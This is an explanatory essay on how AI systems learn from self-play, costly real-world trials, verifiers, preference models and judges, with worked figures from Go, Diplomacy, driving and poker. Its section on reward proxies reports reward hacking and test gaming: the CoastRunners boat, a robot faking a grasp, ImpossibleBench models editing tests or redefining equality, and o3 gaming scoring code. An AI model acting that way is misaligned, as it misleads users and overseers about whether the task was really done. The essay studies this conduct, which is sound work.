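Game programs have produced surprising play without facing this problem. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished professionals, but it was one of the board's 361 points, and the policy network had an output for each of them from the start. AlphaZero independently discovered the 12 most common chess openings, all of them sequences of listed moves. The same kind of search has also found new and better algorithms for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which much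 of computing depends, but only after researchers at DeepMind had recast the problem as a game and decided what would count as a move.

The line is harder to draw with language models, because every possible text is already a combination of tokens on the list. In practice, an idea is available only if the model is likely enough to write it. An idea that would turn up once in a billion attempts is effectively unavailable. Novelty is also hard to confirm. The deferred payment may be new to the buyer, but lawyers call it an earn-out and many contracts contain one, so a model that suggests it may have read about it.

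Direct tests are scarce. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used a task in which players combine elements to discover new ones. DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance but did worse than o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. R1 repeated combinations less often than ordinary language models did, but its new combinations failed more often than those of people or o1. Both models are now old. The task also measures exploration more than invention, because players choose which known elements to combine.

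Introducing the interview with Jang, Patel made a similar distinction about AI research in 2026, saying that models were already good at implementing and running experiments and at tuning settings, but still struggled to choose the next question and to get out of dead ends. This judgement comes from one project, but it is informative because nobody gives a researcher a list of next questions to choose from.

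The best evidence that current systems can invent comes from mathematics, where by late 2026 they had found proofs and counterexamples that specialists had failed to find for decades. The systems had to think up the counterexamples, because no list of candidates existed. But a system working on mathematics can also propose a thousand bad constructions and let a checker discard them. A negotiator can't search this way, because they won't get to the good clause after putting a thousand bad ones to the other side.

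## Cheap practice in games and costly trials elsewhere

AlphaGo Zero began by placing stones at random, and it could afford to play that badly because practice cost so little.

### One turn of the self-play loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the program's training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The best player so far plays 25,000 games against itself, using 1,600 search simulations per move, which take about 0.4 seconds. A training process adjusts the network using positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. Like AlphaZero's network, it learns to predict the search's choices and the game's result. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best player. If it wins more than 55% of them, it becomes the best player and generates the next batch of games.

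The 55% threshold guards against luck. A new network exactly as strong as the old one would win more than 220 of the 400 games only about 2% of the time. AlphaZero later dropped this test and always practised with its latest network, which also worked.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 196 batches. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

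Self-play also supplies opponents of the right strength. A game's result is most informative when both sides are equally likely to win. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, while that of a game one side wins 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits on average, so a beginner who plays only champions learns little from the results. A program that plays itself gets even games at every stage, including after it becomes too strong for any human to match.

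### Where the guarantees stop

Even in games, a program can keep beating its previous version without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that trains only against its latest version learns paper to beat rock, scissors to beat paper, and then rock again.

The usual remedy is to practise against older versions too. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the five-a-side video game Dota 2 in April 2019, played 80% of its practice games against its current self and 20% against past selves (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). In tests for AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues found that plain self-play produced strong players that forgot how to beat some earlier versions. Their lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept the old versions as opponents.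 AlphaStar's full training also included "exploiters", programs trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

In a two-player zero-sum game, training against an even mixture of all past versions leads, in theory, to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each of these strategies guarantees a minimum average result, whatever the opponent does. In a balanced game, a player who follows one will at least break even on average. A program that has learned such a strategy therefore has the same guarantee against human players, even though it has never played one.

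When a game involves cooperation, self-play no longer guarantees a minimum result against new partners. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each can keep left or right. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria. Programs that practise only with each other will settle on one of these by chance and never crash. If they settle on the left, they will crash in France, where other drivers keep right, and more practice of the same kind would only strengthen the habit. Language is the clearest case. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that programs that learned to communicate only with copies of themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with unlimited computing power.

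### Diplomacy, with and without human conventions

The board game Diplomacy mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all reveal their orders at once. Advancing usually takes two units, one to attack and one to support it. The supporting unit can belong to another player, but its order must match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must guess one another's intentions from the moves.

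Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. Even there it was some way from an equilibrium, since a program trained to exploit it won at least 86% of the time.

In a seven-player game, equally good players would each average a score of 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. The team trained DORA a second time, changing only the random starting point. One copy from the first run scored 7.5% among six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% among six from the first. Poor training can't easily explain these low scores, because both runs used the same method. More probably, each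 version had learned conventions that the other had never encountered in training.

The 2022 work put programs into 200 games with 62 people, one program to a game. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. That is close to an even share, so it was not helpless among people, but it was far from the superhuman play it had shown with two players. Two versions of a new program, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third. Diplodocus also trained by self-play, but with a different quantity to maximise:

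expected reward − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the program's policy, τ is a policy trained to imitate people, and D measures how far apart they are. If λ is zero, this is ordinary self-play, and if λ is very large, the program only imitates people. In training, the simulated players had different values of λ, so Diplodocus learned to expect partners who resembled people to varying degrees. In the tournament, Diplodocus played with a small λ. The margins of error are too wide to show that it was better than the best humans. But three experts who judged the games without knowing which program was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

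Self-play can succeed without a guarantee. It has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players have few chances to help one another. OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, yet it could play alongside people, which surprised OpenAI (2019). In Diplomacy, though, human games provided a record of the conventions people use, which more self-play had not.

### How much practice the programs had

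To put the totals on one scale, suppose a person plays eight hours a day, every day of the year, and a board game takes an hour.

| Program | Practice | Training time | Years for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million games | 3 days | 1,700 |
| AlphaGo Zero, longer run | 29 million games | 40 days | 9,900 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 9 hours | 15,100 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 12 hours | 8,200 |
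| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 34 hours | 7,200 |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 version | up to 200 years per agent | 14 days | 600 |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | 10 months | 135,000 |

The AlphaStar figure comes from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) and the Dota figure from OpenAI. Both figures are for round-the-clock play, so the last column shows them multiplied by three. The version of AlphaStar that reached Grandmaster came later and trained for 44 days.

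AlphaZero played nearly 1,400 games of chess a second in training, using 5,000 specialised chips, and Silver and colleagues report that it overtook Stockfish after four hours. Practice has since become much cheaper. Eric Jang told Dwarkesh Patel that KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, cut the computation needed to train a strong Go player 40-fold, and that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars.

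Berner and colleagues expect their method to work for any two-team contest that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Most of what people do outside games doesn't meet that condition, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that collecting so much experience without a simulator can be impractical.

### What a decade of trials allows

The US Food and Drug Administration says that Phase 3 trials, the large final tests of a drug before approval, usually last one to four years. *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Thomas Moore and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the median cost of the trials that decide approval is $19 million.

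A single car trip costs little but provides almost no evidence about safety, because serious crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars must travel to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. If p is the chance of a death in one mile, the chance of n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. At the American rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and even one death would make the test longer.

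In public policy, Finland's basic income experiment paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month during 2017 and 2018. The payments totaled about €27 million, although much of this replaced benefits the recipients would have received anyway. The final results appeared in May 2020.

| Domain | One trial | Time | Cost | Trials in ten years, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | One AlphaZero practice game | 3 seconds | Computing time | 100 million |
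| Drugs | One Phase 3 trial | 1 to 4 years | $19 million | 2 to 10 |
| Driving | 275 million miles | 17 months at Waymo's recent pace | $275 million at $1 a mile | 7 |
| Policy | One basic income experiment | 3 years 4 months | €27 million | 3 |

A drug company can test many compounds at once, and a government can try different policies in different towns. Running trials in parallel produces more results, but it doesn't add rounds, in which the results of one trial shape the next. AlphaGo Zero went through about 196 such rounds in three days. Spending more money doesn't always make more rounds possible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that experiments on people and organisations have social costs, and that societies probably will not and should not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

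### Waymo's two decades and AlphaZero's four hours

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, began as a Google project in 2009 and builds on research from several years earlier. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* recounts that Narayanan and Kapoor liken the development of such cars to self-play. Better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving the software. But this loop has taken about two decades, because each stage needs field trials.

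Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so this comparison needs fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's test.

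At 25 miles an hour, 270 million miles is about 3,700 years of driving on the scale used for the games, more than twice the practice AlphaGo Zero had in its first run. So the amount of practice can't be the whole difference. AlphaGo Zero learned by losing, but Waymo's cars had to be safe before the company could take the drivers out, so its driverless miles contain few of the failures it could learn most from. Waymo makes up for some of this in simulation, where it had driven 10 billion miles by mid-2019, about a thousand for every mile on real roads, though a simulator can leave out whatever its designers did not expect.

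Fortune reported that on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

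These events don't contradict the 82% figure, which is an average over mostly ordinary driving and provides little evidence about closed freeways. They do show how serious the consequences of a single kind of mistake can be. A chess program that blunders in practice starts another game, but after Waymo's cars blundered, they stopped making the freeway trips that could have shown whether a correction worked.

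### Kind and wicked environments

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth classified learning environments by how well they teach, which is separate from how expensive each trial is. In a "kind" environment, feedback is prompt and accurate, and experience improves judgement. In a "wicked" one, feedback is late, missing or misleading, and experience can make judgement worse. His best-known example is a New York doctor of the early twentieth century who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients' tongues with his fingers without washing his hands in between, so he infected them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

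Practice games of chess cost little and give reliable feedback. A well-run drug trial is expensive and slow, but random assignment makes its result trustworthy. Lending can have the opposite problem. A bank gets thousands of results a month, but it sees only whether the people it accepted repay their loans, and never learns what the people it rejected would have done. A drug company can learn more by paying for more trials, but more loans of the same kind would only make the bank surer of whatever its records already suggest.

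Policy trials can be costly and still produce results that are hard to interpret. In 2018, halfway through its basic income experiment, Finland tightened the conditions for ordinary unemployment benefit. The change affected the comparison group more than the people receiving the basic income, so the second year's results mixed the effects of two policies.

In a 2015 paper, Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer defined kind and wicked environments by whether the setting in which people learn matches the one in which they use what they learned. By that definition, self-play was a wicked environment for learning to play with people. DORA received immediate and exact feedback, but only on how well it played with copies of itself.

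### Ways to need fewer trials

One approach is to learn more from each trial. EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Weirui Ye and colleagues, 2021) reports that its median score was 109% of a human tester's. DQN, the 2013–15 system that made Atari a standard test, needed about 500 times as much play for similar results. EfficientZero V2 (2024) extended the method to simulated robots and did better than Dreamer 3 on 50 of 66 tasks. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team's system passed the average human score of 65% on Craftax-classic, a simplified game in the style of Minecraft, after a million steps. Dreamer 3 reached 53% in the same number of steps.

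The same year, Jianlan Luo and colleagues trained real robot arms to near-perfect success at tasks such as inserting memory chips into a circuit board (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*). Each task took one to two and a half hours of practice, with a person stepping in to correct mistakes. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning no longer needs thousands of years of experience for every task. But two hours of Atari contains about 100,000 decisions, each of which the game responds to quickly. No method of this kind comes close to learning from only the three policy experiments that fit into a decade.

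Recorded data lets a system learn from trials that others have already run. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reported that models trained on 500,000 hours of recorded driving predicted traffic better with more data and computing power. The improvement followed a power law, so each further gain of the same proportion required multiplying the resources again. In February 2026 Waymo announced a learned world model, based on Genie 3, to generate events its cars had seldom or never recorded.

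Records show what followed the action someone took, but not what would have followed another. A program that learns only from records can't try the other action to find out, as it could in self-play. Some systems could not even reuse their own experience freely. When Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five on each piece of data two or three times, learning took about twice as long, and with eight uses it might never have become competent. Records from one place may also mislead in another. *Lab vs. Life* takes an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, a sepsis prediction tool made by the medical software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

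Pretraining on text draws on a much larger record, including written accounts of experiments, mistakes and arguments. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) showed how much practice this can save. They took a small language model already trained on a great deal of mathematics and gave it repeated practice on a single problem, using reinforcement learning. Its score on 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the result of training it on about 1,200 problems. One problem can't have taught it that much mathematics. More likely, pretraining had supplied most of the ability and the practice got the model to use it, partly by getting it to set out its answers properly.

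This works best where people have written down what they know. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that companies keep much valuable knowledge secret, and that much of the rest is never written down because employees learn it on the job. Text also can't contain the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

Researchers have begun to automate laboratory experiments. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a system that continuously varies a chemical mixture as it flows through a tube and measures it every half second, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as the group's earlier method. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. Over six rounds the model designed more than 36,000 reactions for making a protein outside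 living cells, and cut the protein's production cost by 40% compared with the best earlier result. However, the system had tested the recipe on only one protein, and people still prepared and loaded the materials.

Six rounds of several thousand reactions each would be an extraordinary number of trials for a person at a lab bench, but it is tiny compared with self-play. So few trials were enough partly because the model had already processed the literature.

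Automation also depends on the quality of the feedback. In 2023 A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. The automated analysis had misread X-ray patterns, often mistaking a known compound for a new one. Other trials are slow because they measure outcomes over years. Robots can prepare a drug and process the samples faster, but a doctor who wants to know how many patients survive for five years still has to wait five years.

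## Clear results and goals that are hard to measure

Five-year survival is the result a doctor wants to know, but it is slow to measure. In other work, there is often something that can be measured quickly but reflects only part of the goal. In a game, the result comes quickly and is itself the goal. But it is a single number for the whole game, so a program still has to work out which of its moves led to it.

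### Spreading one result over many moves

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The simplest solution gives every move equal credit. The program makes all the moves it played slightly more likely after a win and slightly less likely after a loss. The original AlphaGo improved its policy network this way. Many of these adjustments are wrong, because a player can make both good and poor moves in the same game, whatever the result. But poor moves turn up more often in lost games, so the wrong adjustments tend to cancel out over many games.

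How many games this takes depends on how much the move matters. Suppose two moves each win about half the time, but one wins slightly more often, by a fraction δ. The difference begins to stand out from luck after roughly

games with each move ≈ 2 / δ²

The formula gives 200 games for a difference of ten percentage points, 20,000 for one point, and 2 million for a tenth of a point. A neural network can need fewer because what it learns in one position carries over to similar ones, but the formula helps explain why self-play takes millions of games.

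A value function helps identify which moves lost a game. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at five successive turns as 0.50, 0.52, 0.51, 0.20 and 0.18, and then loses, which counts as 0. The changes after each move are +0.02, −0.01, −0.31, −0.02 and −0.18. They add up to −0.50, the difference between the result and the first estimate, and the third move accounts for most of it. If the estimates are poor, the wrong move gets blamed, but training on real results improves the estimates, as it did in noughts and crosses.

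Nobody has to supervise any of this. If a person had spent ten seconds judging each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games, it would have taken nearly seven working years. The accuracy of the result matters even more than the saving in labour. If a referee named the wrong winner in a random 5% of games, every difference in win rate between moves would look 10% smaller, and the program would need about a quarter more games to learn the same thing. If the referee instead favoured whoever held the centre of the board, more games would only make the program better at holding the centre.

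### When the score stands in for the goal

DeepMind rewarded AlphaGo for winning, regardless of the margin, so when the program was ahead it often gave up points to make the win safer. It won its first game against Ke Jie in 2017 by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a now well-known failure of this kind, in a program that had learned to play the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. Players are supposed to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, and it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

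Programmers now meet the same problem in ordinary work, because they often judge a language model's code by whether it passes automatic tests. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, so that no program could follow the description and pass. On one set of tasks, taken from repairs to real software, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Models edited the test files, wrote special cases for the inputs being tested, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. Redefining "equals" is cheating even if a model might reasonably guess that a test is more up to date than a description. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated the cheating, but it also made the models worse at unaltered tasks, where they use the tests to find their mistakes.

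METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of research engineering tasks, and in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set. METR thought the difference arose because o3 could read the scoring code in the first set. A newer model has drawn a similar complaint. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judges, from impression rather than measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

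### Goodhart's law, with numbers

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a language model writes programs, and tests score each one from 0 to 100. In 99 attempts out of 100, the score equals the program's true value, and every value is equally likely. In the remaining attempt, the model cheats and produces a worthless program that scores 100. A user runs n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. On average its true value is

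0.99ⁿ × 100n / (n + 1)

The first part is the chance that no attempt cheats, and the second is the average of the best of n honest scores.

| Attempts | Chance of keeping a cheat | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 99.6 | 36.2 |
| 500 | 99% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

The score keeps rising, while the true value peaks at about ten attempts and then falls sharply. An inspector who checked attempts at random would find the tests right 99% of the time. If the model cheated only once in 10,000 attempts, the true value would peak at 98, after about 100 attempts. So making cheats a hundred times rarer allows only ten times as many attempts before the true value starts to fall.

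The collapse requires large errors. If the score were always within five points of the true value, the chosen program would be at most ten points worse than the best one available, however many attempts the user made.

### Training with verifiers

Outside games, the closest equivalent to a game's result is a verifier, a procedure that automatically checks whether an answer is right. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if a model's final answer matches a stored answer and 0 if it doesn't. This reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. In mathematics, however, a proof checker can examine every step.

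One way to generate many checkable questions is to start from the answers. In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote 520 small programs that generate visual puzzles. One of them picks two angles of a triangle, say 55° and 70°, and calculates that the third is 55°. It then draws the triangle with the third angle marked x, and the puzzle is to find x. Because the program has the answer before it draws the triangle, it never has to interpret the picture. Each program has ten levels of difficulty, and training moves up a level once the model answers well enough, much as self-play keeps providing opponents of the right strength.

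The model answers each question eight times, and each answer's credit depends on how it compares with the other seven. If two of the eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. Before rescaling, each right answer gets a credit of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and every token in an answer gets that answer's credit. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the credits are zero and the model can't learn from the question, so training skips it.

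After this training, three models' average scores on ten outside benchmarks rose by 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points, in one case from 52.6% to 55.2%. The gains are modest, and the benchmarks were not entirely independent, because the team had surveyed several of them when deciding which skills to cover. The method also works only for questions that a program can build backwards from a known answer, such as questions about triangles or charts. A request for advice would be hard to produce that way.

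### Preferences, rubrics and judges

Where no verifier exists, developers usually begin with comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and say which they prefer, and a neural network, called a preference model or reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. In the standard form, the scores predict the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. The score then serves as the reward. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, just as Diplodocus was penalized for departing from human play in Diplomacy.

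In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with only about 900 human comparisons and no hand-written reward. In another of their experiments, a robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging the video.

Preference models can also fail as the boat race did. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so they used one large preference model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then chose the best of many answers according to a small model and checked the choices with the large one. The large model's score followed a simple curve:

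true score ≈ d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the original model's answers, and α and β are constants that depend on the small model. The true score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls. With larger preference models and more comparisons, optimization could generally go further before the true score fell.

A written rubric divides one vague judgement into many narrower ones. For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 medical conversations. An answer might gain points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or lose them for suggesting a dangerous dose. A language model checks the answer against each criterion and adds up the points. This makes it clear why an answer scored badly, but the doctors had to think of each criterion in advance, and an answer can meet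 them all and still be confusing to read.

Developers also ask a language model which of two answers is better. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices 85% of the time when neither called a tie, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. But models used as judges in that period tended to favour longer answers, and some changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Agreement on ordinary answers is also weak evidence that a judge will be reliable on answers that another model has learned to write for it. The judge may approve those answers even when they are bad, just as the inspector in the example above would have approved the tests.

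### What transfers between checkable and open-ended tasks

Verifiers and preference models are usually used with different training questions, so it is hard to tell whether the reward or the questions cause a difference in results. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same method on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many academic fields, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from a verifier or from a preference model that was not given the correct answer. In every case, the model wrote up to 3,072 tokens and received a single number as its reward at the end.

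| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Academic questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Academic questions, preference model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
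| Chat, preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics and programming scores are percentages of problems solved. The chat scores are percentages of comparisons won against a fixed opponent, with another language model as the judge.

Training transferred better from chat to mathematics than from mathematics to chat. Training on chat with a preference model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with a verifier did. Training with the verifier also improved chat a good deal, but far less than training on chat did. More checkable questions did not help, since a model that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. The preference model was not enough by itself either, since using it on mathematics problems, which leave little room for good answers to differ, raised the AlpacaEval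 score only to 34.3. Training with the verifier kept a small advantage on the hardest competition problems, with 14.3% solved against 11.7% for the preference model. Training with the verifier first and then the preference model gave the best MATH500 score, 83.2, and a score of 80.3 on Arena-Hard.

A reward with no access to correct answers greatly improved the model's mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good preference model may recognise some of what makes reasoning correct. The model being trained probably had much of the ability already, as did the language model that improved so much by practising on one problem. With 1,000 chat prompts, its MATH500 score reached 76.4, and larger sets added little, while its AlpacaEval score rose from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000. Neater answers don't explain all of the gain in mathematics, since reasoning errors fell from 26.6%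 of the MATH500 problems to about 20%.

The chat results need more caution, because they show that training on one model of human taste raises the scores given by another. When the team replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best AlpacaEval score dropped from 61.2 to 21.9, though the three re-judged models stayed in the same order. The pattern also held in a model twice the size. But the training lasted only 60 rounds, too short to show whether the true quality of the answers would eventually fall, as it did in OpenAI's 2022 experiment. Answering one chat message is also very different from running a laboratory or negotiating a contract.

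### Judging which research is worth doing

People have to make some decisions without an answer to check them against. When a scientist chooses a project, for example, the result may take years to arrive, and nobody learns what the rejected projects would have found.

Hassabis discussed this ability, which scientists call taste, at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru on 17 February 2026. According to the transcript in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT*, he called taste a mixture of intuition and creativity and said it was probably the hardest thing for machines to mimic. He thinks people develop it only by doing research, and that machines will need to experiment actively too. The institute's director, Govindan Rangarajan, objected to training on human feedback because averaging many people's opinions pulls the result towards the middle. He suggested apprenticing a model to a single outstanding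 scientist instead.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only judgements they felt strongly about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text. The team then kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimates that researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

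The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general tests of carrying out tasks independently.

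TASTE measures agreement with researchers, which is a stand-in for the goal. Nobody carried out the projects in its 92 pairs to see which were better. Keeping only the pairs on which people agree makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the disputed cases, where good taste might matter most. *TastyBench* instead uses an outcome, the rate at which papers gather citations, and finds that leading models predict it badly. Its developers suspect that this measure is flawed too, and citations do depend on fashion and fame as well as merit. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents three benchmarks for the kind of arguments philosophers make, which experiments can't settle.

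In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small language models, including deception and flattery, and that their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Because these faults could be scored, the agents could try a method, check the result and try again, which nobody can do when comparing two research proposals. Anthropic adds that its tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that it did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

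Workplaces have both tasks with clear results and tasks with goals that are hard to measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, although two of the six lead its own index of AI capabilities. In an online essay, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) recommends giving AI the safety problems that can be scored with an easily checked number, so that people can spend their time on threat models and new metrics. One problem the essay lists as hard to score this way is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

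## Poker and the step to hidden information

Poker players cannot see one another's cards, which makes chess-style search unreliable, and programs did not beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em until the winter of 2016–17.

### Bluffing and equilibrium

Suppose there is £100 in the pot and one decision left for each player. Ann has either a winning hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and only she knows which. She can bet £100, or check, which means showing her cards without betting. If she bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in £100.

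If Ann bets only when she has a winning hand, Bob should always fold. She then wins £100 half the time, for an average of £50. If she bets with every hand, Bob should always call. She then wins £200 half the time and loses £100 the other half, which again averages £50. She does better by betting with every winning hand and half of the worthless ones. She then averages £75 whether Bob always calls (½ × £200 − ¼ × £100) or always folds (¾ × £100).

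Bob can also limit her to £75 by calling half of her bets. Neither Ann nor Bob can now gain by changing strategy, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The exploitability of a strategy is how much worse it does than an equilibrium strategy against the opponent's best reply. Never bluffing and always bluffing each have an exploitability of £25.

A strategy with low exploitability is hard to beat, but it may win less against a weak player than other strategies would. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays each move a third of the time only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock.

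### Why chess-style search fails

A chess program can stop its search at a position and use an estimate of that position's value. In poker, a bet with a worthless hand has no fixed value. When Ann makes such a bet, she gains £100 if Bob expects no bluffs and folds, but loses £100 if he expects many and calls. What he should expect depends on how she plays her other hands.

Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, use rock-paper-scissors to show how looking ahead can fail when information is hidden. One player chooses secretly, and then the other chooses. If the first player's program looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will play the equilibrium mix, all three moves have a value of zero. The program may therefore choose rock every time, and an opponent who notices will switch to paper.

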